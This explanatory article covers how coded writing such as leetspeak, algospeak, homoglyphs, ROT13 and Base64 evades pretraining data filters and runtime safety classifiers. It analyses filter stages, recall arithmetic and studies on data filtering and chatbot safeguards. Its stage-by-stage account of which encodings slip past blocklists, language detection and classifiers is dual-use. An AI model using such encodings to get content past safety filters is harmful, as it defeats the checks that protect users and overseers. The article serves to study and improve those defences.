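# How coded and obfuscated web text gets past pretraining filters and safety classifiers

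## Coded text and the two places where text is filtered

Coded text is writing whose form someone has changed so that some readers can still understand it but software has more trouble recognising it. Examples include leetspeak ("h3llo"), algospeak (the substitute vocabulary used on TikTok and YouTube), look-alike letters from other alphabets, and simple ciphers. People have written this way online since the 1980s. Coded text can now get past filters in two places. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, filter the web text they use to train them. Social media platforms and chatbot operators also run classifiers that score posts, prompts and replies for harmful content as they arrive.

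"The protest starts at noon" is a harmless sentence. Here it is in six coded versions:

| Version | Text | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | The proatest startz at nune | Sound, word order, much of the look |
| Leetspeak | Th3 pr0t3st st4rts 4t n00n | Rough look, word order |
| Homoglyphs | The рrоtеst starts at nооn | Look (almost exactly), word order |
| Algospeak code word | The music festival starts at noon | Word order and grammar, but nothing of the word "protest" |
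| ROT13 | Gur cebgrfg fgnegf ng abba | A reversible rule, plus word order and word lengths |
| Base64 | VGhlIHByb3Rlc3Qgc3RhcnRzIGF0IG5vb24= | Only a reversible rule |

The homoglyph version contains five Cyrillic letters that look the same as Latin letters in most fonts but have different character codes, so a search for "protest" finds nothing. "Music festival" is a code phrase that social media users have adopted for protests. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it a second time restores the original. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as plain characters, and email programs use it for attachments. It takes the underlying bits six at a time and writes each group as one of 64 characters, so every three letters become four characters, and spaces are encoded too.

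### What a reader needs to recover the meaning

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted coded expressions by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They deliberately left out motive and topic. Their taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 finer mechanisms. The classes fall roughly into four groups according to what the reader needs to recover the meaning: eyesight, pronunciation, community knowledge or a key.

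The taxonomy's category of orthographic transformation covers look-alike digits and symbols, stray spaces or punctuation inside a word, and asterisks in place of letters. Anyone who reads the language can usually decode these by sight, even without having seen them before. Homoglyphs are the extreme case, because a human reader doesn't notice that there is anything to decode.

Phonetic substitution respells a word so that it sounds close to the original, though the spelling may be very different. Readers can understand "gr8" and "nune" by saying them aloud.

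The broadest group of coded text requires community knowledge to decode: ordinary words with a second meaning, initialisms and clipped words, nicknames ("The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson), euphemisms, metaphors and most emoji. The text itself gives no clue to the coded meaning. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes algospeak as organic, community-driven and dependent on shared context, which distinguishes it from text that researchers deliberately alter to fool a classifier. Some classes only partly belong to this group. A reader who has never seen "unalive" can work it out from its parts, and a word swapped for its Spanish equivalent is opaque only to people who don't know Spanish or filters that don't cover it.

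The last group in the taxonomy, formal encoding systems, requires the reader to know a rule. It includes ROT13, numbers that stand for positions in the alphabet, messages hidden in every second letter, and Pig Latin. The coded text may look nothing like the original, but a reader who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. The rules for ROT13 and Base64 are public, so these encodings hide text only from software that doesn't try to decode it.

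Firoozfar and colleagues marked 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, and 257 of them (14.8%) combined two or more classes. Some emoji served as instructions, such as a left-pointing arrow after a string of letters, which means the string should be read backwards. Phonetic substitution appeared in 331 posts, orthographic changes in 151 and formal encoding in only 63. The researchers enriched the sample with posts containing likely coded terms, so these counts are a poor guide to how common each kind is online. They do suggest that spelling with digits in place of letters, the kind most people think of first, is a minority of the coded text a filter has to handle.

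### From bulletin boards to TikTok

Leetspeak comes from the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, computers that people dialled into by modem to post messages and swap files. The name is short for "elite", a status that gave users on some boards access to extra folders, games and chat rooms. According to *1337*, an entry at Dictionary.com, users began by shortening words for convenience ("u" for "you"). When administrators cracked down on what they were sharing, users started putting digits and symbols into words to escape detection, and sometimes just to be different. Evasion was probably never the only motive. Much of leetspeak was a joke and a way to show membership, and gamers kept using it long after the boards had gone.

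Algospeak is a blend of "algorithm" and "speak". The Quint, an Indian news site, traces the word in its present sense to a tweet of December 2021. Wilton (2025), in *algospeak*, found an older tweet, from May 2016, but it was about online "filter bubbles". The word spread after Taylor Lorenz wrote about it in the Washington Post in April 2022. The habit is older, and in 2018 the researcher Emily van der Nagel had already coined "Voldemorting" for never naming a person or topic directly, after the Harry Potter villain whom other characters call You-Know-Who.

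Algospeak uses leetspeak's methods and adds others. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) describes seven strategies on TikTok, from replacing letters with symbols and emoji to deliberate spoonerisms. It also notes that platforms publish no list of forbidden words, so users have to guess. They put asterisks into harmless words just in case, and they keep doing it on sites that don't monitor text at all. Much of the coded text on the web therefore contains nothing that filters were looking for.

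Individual code words can be short-lived. Wilton cites "cute winter boots", which appeared on TikTok in January 2025 as a reference to resistance to the new Trump administration. The phrase evaded TikTok's moderation algorithm and also exploited the app's tendency to promote videos about products. Wilton expected it to fade as TikTok recognized the code and spring arrived.

The people who write this way have little in common. Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025), in *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame*, interviewed 15 sex education professionals who misspell words, avoid them or use code words to keep their videos up. One creator who said "seggs" spent two or three months answering commenters who complained that she couldn't spell the subject she taught. Groups that try to make drug use less dangerous also mask their words, and *Problematizing content moderation by social media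 platforms* warns that this can make their advice unclear or hard to find. Hughes and colleagues report that queer, disabled and Black creators invent most of the new forms on TikTok, and that critics of the Chinese government have long relied on soundalikes.

Extremists use the same tools. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe manually reviewed comments on a TikTok video of an Elon Musk speech, which had about 131,000 comments. They found emoji, numbers and symbols standing for neo-Nazi themes, and some commenters were teaching others how to use them. One comment section can't show how widespread this is, but it does show that people can use coded language to recruit as well as to conceal. Since a health educator and an extremist may use the same mechanism, detecting it shows only that a text is coded, not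 that it is harmful.

### Tokens

Language models and most modern classifiers process text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Its builders derive its fixed vocabulary from ordinary text, so common words tend to get their own token and rare strings break into fragments.

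Take a tokenizer that keeps common words whole and never puts letters and digits in the same token. The word "protest" goes in as one token. "Pr0t3st" becomes five:

- plain: protest
- coded: pr | 0 | t | 3 | st

The exact split varies by tokenizer. Here the two versions share no tokens, so what a classifier has learned about the token for "protest" doesn't directly help it with the other five. To recognize the coded word, it must have seen similar fragments in training or infer the word from context. The coded version also takes more tokens, an effect known as token inflation. ROT13 and Base64 produce fragments too, but "music festival" consists of ordinary tokens that don't mark the sentence as unusual.

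### Counting what a filter misses

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught items that are harmful. A harmful item that the filter misses is a false negative, and a harmless item that it catches is a false positive.

- recall = harmful items caught ÷ all harmful items
- precision = harmful items caught ÷ all items caught

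Suppose 50 posts out of 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 60 posts, 40 of them harmful. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Its precision is 40/60, about 67%. There are 10 false negatives and 20 false positives.

Now suppose that 10 of the 50 harmful posts are coded, and that the filter catches 38 of the 40 plain ones but only 2 of the 10 coded ones. Overall recall is still 80%, but it is 95% on plain text and 20% on coded text. Someone who saw only the overall figure wouldn't know that the filter misses most of the text written to evade it. If the people who labelled the test posts couldn't read the code either, they would have marked all 10 coded posts as harmless. Measured recall would then rise to 38/40, or 95%, and the two coded posts that the filter correctly caught would count as false positives and lower its measured precision.

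Firoozfar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to mark the coded expressions in their posts, harmful or not, first without a taxonomy and then with theirs in the prompt. Recall rose from 48% to 62%, while precision fell from 79% to 71%. Counted by post instead of by expression, recall rose from 59% to 95% for posts with formal encodings such as ROT13, and from 80% to 94% for posts with visual respellings. The gain on formal encodings probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers defined the classes themselves and then scored by them. Even so, it suggests that the model missed ciphers partly because it hadn't been told to look for them.

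### Before training and in a running service

Text is first filtered before a language model is trained. A developer collects a pretraining corpus, mostly from the web, runs a filter that keeps or drops whole documents, and trains the model on what remains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 190 million tokens per processor-hour if that run covered the whole corpus. This speed depends on a keyword check that takes little compute and clears most documents before they reach a classifier. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by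 Anthropic, a commercial developer, with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Because no one is waiting for a decision on any one document, a pretraining filter can run for days, and a developer who dislikes the result can run it again. But the filter can use only a little computation on each document, because corpora hold hundreds of millions of documents or more. That is also far too many for people to check the individual decisions.

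In a running service, the constraints are nearly the reverse. A classifier scores each message while somebody waits for it to appear or for the chatbot to answer, and the operator pays for every score. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared the usual classifiers, which need expensive graphics processors, with simpler ones that run on ordinary chips. On one dataset, the best simple classifier matched the best large one at about a fifth of the deployment cost. On another, the simple classifiers were confidently wrong, which is a problem for a design that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model, because it won't send on a confident false negative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, reports that classifying the whole exchange made the system more robust but took 50% more computation than the previous generation.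 The researchers then used a cascade of classifiers to reduce the computation.

Still, a service can review important cases a second time, whereas documents in a pretraining corpus don't get that kind of review. Anthropic reports that a classifier for nuclear-weapons content flagged some conversations that were only about the news, and that a further step correctly cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. Social media platforms can pass doubtful posts to human moderators.

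The larger difference is what happens after a miss. A false negative in a running service lets through one post or one answer. The operator may later find it in the logs or hear about it from a user, and can then update the classifier without changing the model. However, a disguise that works once will work for everyone who learns it until the operator updates the classifier.

A false negative before training stays in the corpus, and the model may learn from it. That knowledge is hard to remove later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. With filtering alone, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens. Adding a standard "unlearning" procedure after training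 raised that only to about 150,000, whereas suppressing the knowledge during pretraining raised it to about 2.1 million. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering much more effective, with larger models that resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining, but they measured answers to biology questions, not how well the model predicts medical text. Both papers suggest that attempts to remove knowledge after training are weak.

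For open-weight models, the pretraining filter may be the only one that matters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the safety classifier. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and only a safeguard at the time of use can help with that.

The two kinds of filter are tuned differently because their mistakes have different consequences. A wrongful flag in a running service affects a person, while wrongly dropping a web page only removes a little training data, so low precision is acceptable in a pretraining filter. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter for this reason, and discarded the 8.42% of their pretraining documents that matched their list of key terms closely enough. This catches more of the documents that contain the terms, but it still misses a document whose author has respelled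 all of them.

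## How a pretraining filter handles a coded document, stage by stage

A pretraining filter is a series of separate tests, most of which don't check for harm. Those tests remove menus, spam, repeated pages and text in the wrong language. They also remove some coded text for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Suppose that a developer wants to keep a language model from learning to bake bread, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One web page carries this text:

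> The sourdough is ready when a spoonful of it floats in water. Mix it with the flour and leave the dough to rest. Fold the dough four times in the first two hours. Then shape the loaf and keep it in a cool place until the morning. Bake the sourdough until the crust is dark.

A second page has a lightly misspelled copy, with "sowerdoe" for "sourdough" and "doe" for "dough". A third has the whole text in ROT13, starting with "Gur fbheqbhtu vf ernql". Developers order the stages differently, but the three copies would go through roughly these tests.

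### Address and language

Many filters look up a page's address in a blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the multilingual corpus OSCAR 22.01 used one called UT1, a set of themed lists usually used to control internet access in schools. Its adult list has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. The lookup ignores the text, so the filter removes all three copies if the site is on the list and keeps them all otherwise.

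The next test estimates what language a page is in, usually from short sequences of letters. C4 is a widely used English corpus made from one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its language filter keeps a page only if a program called langdetect gives it at least a 0.99 probability of being English (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*). The misspelled copy should pass, since 51 of its 55 words are unchanged. The ROT13 copy almost certainly fails, because sequences like "gur" and "vf" are rare in English.

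A newer pipeline might not discard a ROT13 page at this point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data behind Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company first sorted web pages into mathematics, code and other technical subjects, then split the rest into English and non-English. The non-English pages went through a similar pipeline with rules adapted to each language. A ROT13 page could be classified as non-English, or even as code, and stay in the data unless a later rule removed it.

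### Quality rules

Quality rules check the form of a text. C4's filters drop lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and they drop documents with fewer than five sentences. Another set of rules comes from MassiveWeb, the web corpus DeepMind built for its Gopher model. Reflection AI says rules of this kind are common near the start of web pipelines and cites the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large public corpus, as an example.

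Reflection AI also lists the signals it computed for each page. Here are some of them for the bread document, with a Base64 copy added because it behaves differently from ROT13:

| Measure | Plain | Misspelled | ROT13 | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Words | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Mean word length (characters) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 364 |
| Share of common function words | 44% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
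| Hash signs and ellipses per word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words containing no letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function words counted here are "a", "and", "in", "is", "it", "of", "the", "to" and "with". Real lists of such words, known as stop words, are longer.

Pipelines set different thresholds, but the exact values hardly matter for these copies. The ROT13 copy has no stop words, so any rule that requires some will drop it. It passes every other test in the table, and in C4, which has no stop-word rule among its main filters, only language identification could remove it. The Base64 copy is a single "word" of 364 characters without a full stop, so it fails C4's line rule and would fail any sensible limit on word length. The misspelled copy is so close to the plain one on every measure that almost any threshold that keeps one will keep the other.

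For whole documents, quality rules discard heavy ciphers and let light coding through, as commonly expected. Symbol ratios contribute less than one might think, because the usual ratio counts only hash signs and ellipses, not the digits in leetspeak. "Pr0t3st" also counts as an ordinary word because it contains at least one letter. A code word such as "music festival" looks normal on every measure.

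Few people encipher a whole web page, and a filter is much less likely to remove a coded passage inside an ordinary one. Suppose that the ROT13 text is one comment in an English forum thread of 1,000 words, 44% of them stop words. The comment lowers the share for the whole page only to about 42%, so the page passes with the coded text still in it. C4's line rule would remove a Base64 string on its own line but keep a ROT13 sentence that ended in a full stop.

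Developers also have reasons to loosen these rules. Reflection AI found that MassiveWeb's standard thresholds would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its curated technical web text, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. Some of its rules for program files directly target encoded material, such as hexadecimal dumps, but the aim was to remove noise that a model can't learn from.

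Reflection AI applied a quality classifier after the rules, and this step may remove more lightly coded text than any safety filter does. Reflection AI started with 100.8 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, the quality rules left 14.9 trillion and the classifier left 6.7 trillion. The classifier ranks pages by their writing, not their subject matter, so it would probably give a page full of misspellings a low score but might not do the same to a well-written page with a handful of coded terms. Reflection AI tested it on well-written pages about taboo subjects, as a case that a quality classifier might get wrong.

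### Duplicates and blocked terms

Duplicate removal usually has an exact and an approximate step. The exact step computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and deletes pages whose hashes match. The bread copies all have different hashes, so this step deletes none of them.

In the approximate step, Reflection AI split each document into overlapping sequences of tokens and looked for pairs of documents that shared many sequences. It then compared most candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. With five-word sequences, the plain and misspelled copies share 34 of their 68 distinct sequences, and their edit distance is only 4 words out of 55. Depending on the thresholds, the filter might well treat them as duplicates and keep the one it ranks higher. The ROT13 copy shares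 no sequences with either of them.

The order of the stages therefore matters. If duplicate removal comes first, the filter may delete the misspelled copy as a worse version of the plain one, and a blocklist may then delete the plain one. If the blocklist comes first, it removes the plain copy, and duplicate removal has nothing to match the misspelled copy against. Reflection AI removed near-duplicates before applying its quality rules and classifiers, which is the better order for catching lightly coded text, but only when the text also exists in plain form.

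The term blocklist is the first stage that looks for unwanted content in the text itself. Suppose the developer's list contains "sourdough" and "dough". The plain copy contains both words, while the misspelled and enciphered copies contain neither. C4's filter discards any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Reflection AI counted blocked terms using a list for each page's detected language. If its software classified the ROT13 page as a foreign language, it would have searched the page for that language's blocked terms instead of the English ones.

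The last stage is a classifier trained on labelled examples. It has a fair chance of catching the misspelled copy, because "flour", "loaf" and "crust" are still there. It could catch the ROT13 copy only if it had learned something about the cipher. However, many designs run the classifier only on pages that the blocklist has flagged, and in those designs neither coded copy reaches it.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

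To build the blocklist for the *Deep Ignorance* filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 biology papers that the creators of a safety benchmark had marked as containing knowledge related to biological threats. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search the 15,231 papers in their training split for scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text. They then asked the model whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

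A simple text search checks each document for the terms on this list. If a document contains two or more of the terms, the filter escalates it to a classifier. Of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining data, 91.58%, or about 375 million, stayed in the dataset with no further check.

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model, that the researchers trained further on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at 0.0105, so even a low score was enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those the blocklist escalated.

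O'Brien and colleagues also tried the blocklist alone, removing everything it caught. On questions about hazardous biology, the model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%, the one trained on data filtered by the blocklist alone 29.9%, and the one trained on data filtered by both stages 30.5%. On general benchmarks, the same three models averaged 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.4%. In this design, the classifier only returns harmless documents to the corpus, so it can't remove anything the blocklist let through.

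The recall of such a pipeline is a product:

recall = blocklist hit rate × classifier hit rate

The blocklist hit rate is the share of harmful documents that the blocklist escalates. The classifier hit rate is the share of those escalated documents that the classifier flags. Take 1,000 harmful documents, 900 of them plain and 100 coded. The following rates are invented:

- plain: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93, so the pipeline removes 838 of 900
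- coded: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, so it removes 6 of 100

Overall recall is 84%. A perfect classifier would raise recall on coded documents only from 6% to 10%, because the other 90 documents never reach it. Keeping the mediocre classifier and doubling the blocklist's hit rate to 20% would raise it to 12%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist's recall at 98.21%, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it catches coded text. Most of the harmful documents in their test were scientific papers, or versions of those papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rewriting changed the genre but not the spelling. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already escalated, so they could not include any coded page it had missed.

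### The cost of classifying everything

The obvious repair is to drop the blocklist and classify every document. The 0.83% of training computation that O'Brien and colleagues give as the cost of filtering makes the classifier sound more expensive to run than it was. Their breakdown shows that the figure covers the whole effort for both phases of training:

| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B: labelling documents | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ |
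| Llama 3.3 70B: generating synthetic data | 1.33 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ |
| Classifying escalated pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifying escalated documents from the final training phase | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ |

Half of the total, which excludes the text search, went to generating synthetic data. Running the classifier took about 0.25% of the training computation.

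Classifying every document would take about 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations. This estimate divides the compute used for classification in each phase by the share of documents that the blocklist escalated, which was 8.42% in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. Adding the one-off compute brings the total to about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, or 3.5% of the 3.14 × 10²² used for training. This assumes that escalated documents are of average length. They are probably longer, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms, so 3.5% is more likely too high than too low.

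Classification's share of training computation also shrinks as models grow, because a larger model needs more computation per token and the classifier doesn't. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, over three times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. By the same arithmetic, classifying the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Beam's final mixture would take roughly 0.7% of the computation used for its pretraining. For a large developer, saving computation is no longer a strong reason to use a word list to select which documents the classifier checks.

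### Filters that score every document

In Anthropic's experiment with removing information about weapons of mass destruction, Chen and colleagues scored every document. They compared six ways of finding such text, ranging from searching for the names of dangerous things to giving written instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model. Claude did best on labelled test documents, with an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the smaller model to score it.

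Filtering at the chosen threshold lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers report this as a 33% relative drop because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant loss on the harmless benchmarks.

The researchers also tried a two-step filter, with the small model followed by Claude. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from their test documents, which were all answers to science questions written by Claude. Coded text differs even more from those clean, fluent answers, and they didn't test any, so a high score on synthetic documents is weak evidence of how well a filter handles coded text.

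*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored each text with two classifiers, a prompted language model with 7 billion parameters and a lighter model trained on labelled examples, and kept the higher score. A harmful document gets through only if both classifiers miss it, whereas in a two-stage pipeline it gets through if either stage misses it. If one classifier caught 60% of coded documents and the other 50%, the pair would catch at least 60%, and 80% if their misses were independent. The misses may well not be independent, since a cipher that one model cannot decode is likely to defeat the other too.

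The same researchers had a model rewrite the harmful pages they caught, rather than just deleting them, as explanations of the risks or as conversations in which somebody refuses a request. This and other changes cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers out of their model from 38.8% to 8.4%. A page that both classifiers miss goes into training unchanged. The researchers tested the classifiers on held-out ordinary FineWeb pages that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had scored for safety. If GPT-4o-mini couldn't read a coded page, its label for the page would be wrong too.

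The same problem affects HarmFormer, a small classifier trained at Microsoft to distinguish web pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safer Pretraining*). GPT-4o labelled both its training pages and its test pages. Against those labels, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. GPT-4o's own recall was only 0.79 when measured against two human experts' labels for 491 pages. Even those pages came mainly from a set that GPT-4o had flagged as possibly harmful out of a million, so a coded page that GPT-4o missed had little chance of reaching the experts.

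HarmFormer works only in English, and its recall on uncoded pages promoting hate or violence was just 0.44. Its limit is 1,024 tokens, which a coded page reaches sooner because coding inflates the token count. Mendu and colleagues didn't test it on coded text, and they left training a model on the filtered data for later work.

None of these four groups reports its filter's recall on coded text. The 10% in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. A developer could easily measure it by encoding a sample of documents that the filter already catches and counting how many it still removes. To catch more coded text, the developer could also convert a copy of each document to standard spelling before filtering, or add coded examples to the classifier's training data.

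Current practice may be further behind than these research projects suggest. For Beam, Reflection AI filtered out sexual content and removed sensitive personal information. It describes detection tailored to individual harms as work for future training runs, and its short account of safety filtering doesn't mention coded text. Other developers disclose less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters in very general terms, if at all.

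### What aggressive filtering removes

To miss fewer harmful documents, a developer can lengthen the blocklist or lower the classifier's threshold, but both changes also remove more harmless text. In the test where the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist reached 98.21% recall, its precision was 44.02%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. More than a third of the test documents were harmful. The share is far smaller on the open web, so the blocklist's precision must be lower there.

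The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained lost little performance on average, but an average can hide losses on particular subjects or for particular groups of people.

C4's word list is the best-documented case. By Dodge and colleagues' counts, it removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to reject a page. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics.

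The word list also affected dialects unevenly. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists at all when building corpora from the web.

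Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to fresh samples of Common Crawl and measured how many sentences naming people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group, though the two that removed the most also removed more sentences about women than about men. Filters that kept only text resembling Wikipedia or pages from popular links removed between 11% and 45%, and they removed more sentences about men.

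These results point to a risk in the simplest way to catch light coding, which is to drop pages with too many unfamiliar spellings. Writers of African American English, learners of English and people who type quickly also use spellings that standard word lists don't contain. A rule strict enough to catch "sowerdoe" would probably remove many of their pages too.

Word lists can also increase coded text's share of the training data on a subject, because they remove more of the plain text than of the coded text. The word "sex" is on C4's list, so a health educator's page that uses it is removed, while the same page with "seggs" throughout can stay.

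## What has got into training corpora, and how much a small leak teaches a model

Coded text in a pretraining corpus is hard to count because the obvious tools for finding it are the filters that missed it. Tokenizer vocabularies offer some indirect evidence, since common strings get their own tokens. Some companies publish their vocabularies even though they keep their training data secret, so anyone can search these vocabularies for strings that one wouldn't expect to be common.

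In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens longer than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which OpenAI has also used in o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A panel of six experts labelled 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 related to online gambling, 219 to pornography and 47 to video sites, while the other 48 related to unofficial game servers or made little sense. The vocabulary of GPT-4, the previous model, contained no polluted Chinese tokens of this length. The share was far lower in other companies' vocabularies, such as 1% in Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17% in DeepSeek's.

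The panel used a broad definition, covering anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" in mainstream Chinese, and it counted phrases such as "watch online" and "free video". Most of the 773 aren't coded. "Everyday lottery", for example, is plain advertising that an ordinary blocklist could catch. But some are code words. "Green grass" looks harmless, and only a web search revealed that it refers to a well-known piece of pornographic software. A blocklist that included "green grass" would also remove pages about lawns.

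Some of this spam sits inside ordinary pages. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, the researchers found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and gambling text at the top and bottom. One gambling term appeared 67 times. A filter that judges whole documents has to keep the spam along with the news or discard both.

### From a token's number to its frequency

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much spam there was from the token numbers assigned by byte-pair encoding, the usual method of building a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. It numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number generally means a common string.

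In natural language, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a regularity known as Zipf's law. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies from corpora that they could inspect, counted every token, and fitted a similar relationship:

frequency ≈ e^a × (token number)^b

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data, and b is negative. If b were −1, token 100,000 would be twice as common as token 200,000. Real tokens scatter around the curve, so the researchers fitted one curve through the middle of the scatter to give the estimate, and two more, near the top and bottom, to give a range. Ranges derived from one corpus contained the true frequencies in another at least 96% of the time, except for the corpus Dolma, where this fell to 60–69%.

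The method estimated that 3.13% of mC4's Chinese text was polluted. When the researchers checked the tokens by hand, they found the true share was 2.14%. The estimate was about 46% too high, but it was accurate enough to show the rough scale of the problem.

There is no true figure for GPT-4o to check the estimate against. The researchers picked one token, the name of a Japanese adult film actress, which is number 185,946 in the vocabulary. The middle curve put its share of the Chinese text at 0.000085%. The name makes up only about one part in 5,900 of the text on the Common Crawl pages that contain it, so pages of that kind would account for about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. To test this, the researchers mixed such pages into the Pile, an open research corpus, at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name came out as number 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and clearly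 different shares of these pages gave clearly different positions. But the Pile is mostly English, so the test supports an estimate of 0.5% for a whole corpus better than for its Chinese part.

The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". That ratio is probably too high. The two have almost the same token numbers, but the paper's formula weights each token by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for nearly all of the ratio.

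### Poorly learned, or filtered out

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal long Chinese tokens. It could repeat only 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of the normal ones. These results can be interpreted in two ways, with opposite implications for how well OpenAI's filter worked.

Zhang and colleagues think the spam was in the model's pretraining data but not in the data for the later stages of training, when developers teach it to answer questions. They think the model therefore learned which spam phrases occur together without learning to explain them. They point out that GPT-4o, given one polluted token, tends to produce others.

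Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from unfiltered text and then filtered the text it used to train the model. The tokens would have stayed in the vocabulary but received little or no training, and such tokens are known to cause nonsensical answers. If so, the model's confused answers are a sign that the filter worked. The model's tendency to answer one polluted token with another doesn't rule this out, because barely trained tokens may have similar representations in a model.

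GPT-4-turbo explained 72.2% of the same strings and repeated all of them. Its vocabulary doesn't contain them as single tokens, so it processes them as shorter pieces that appear in many other contexts. Much of GPT-4o's trouble therefore seems to come from the tokens themselves and not from a failure to learn what the phrases mean. This is consistent with either reading, and also with a partly successful filter. GPT-4o's vocabulary does show that the text OpenAI used to build it contained a great deal of spam.

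This evidence covers spam and code words, but not ciphers. A ROT13 word would have to be extremely common to get its own token, so the absence of such tokens from a vocabulary is very weak evidence of how much enciphered text the corpus contains. Studying smaller leaks requires other methods.

### Ten megabytes of French

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the report by Radford, Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, describes the best-known small leak. The researchers removed non-English pages from their corpus of about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, but a language detector later found 10 megabytes of French, which is 0.025% of the corpus. Translation researchers were using about 500 times as much French text at the time.

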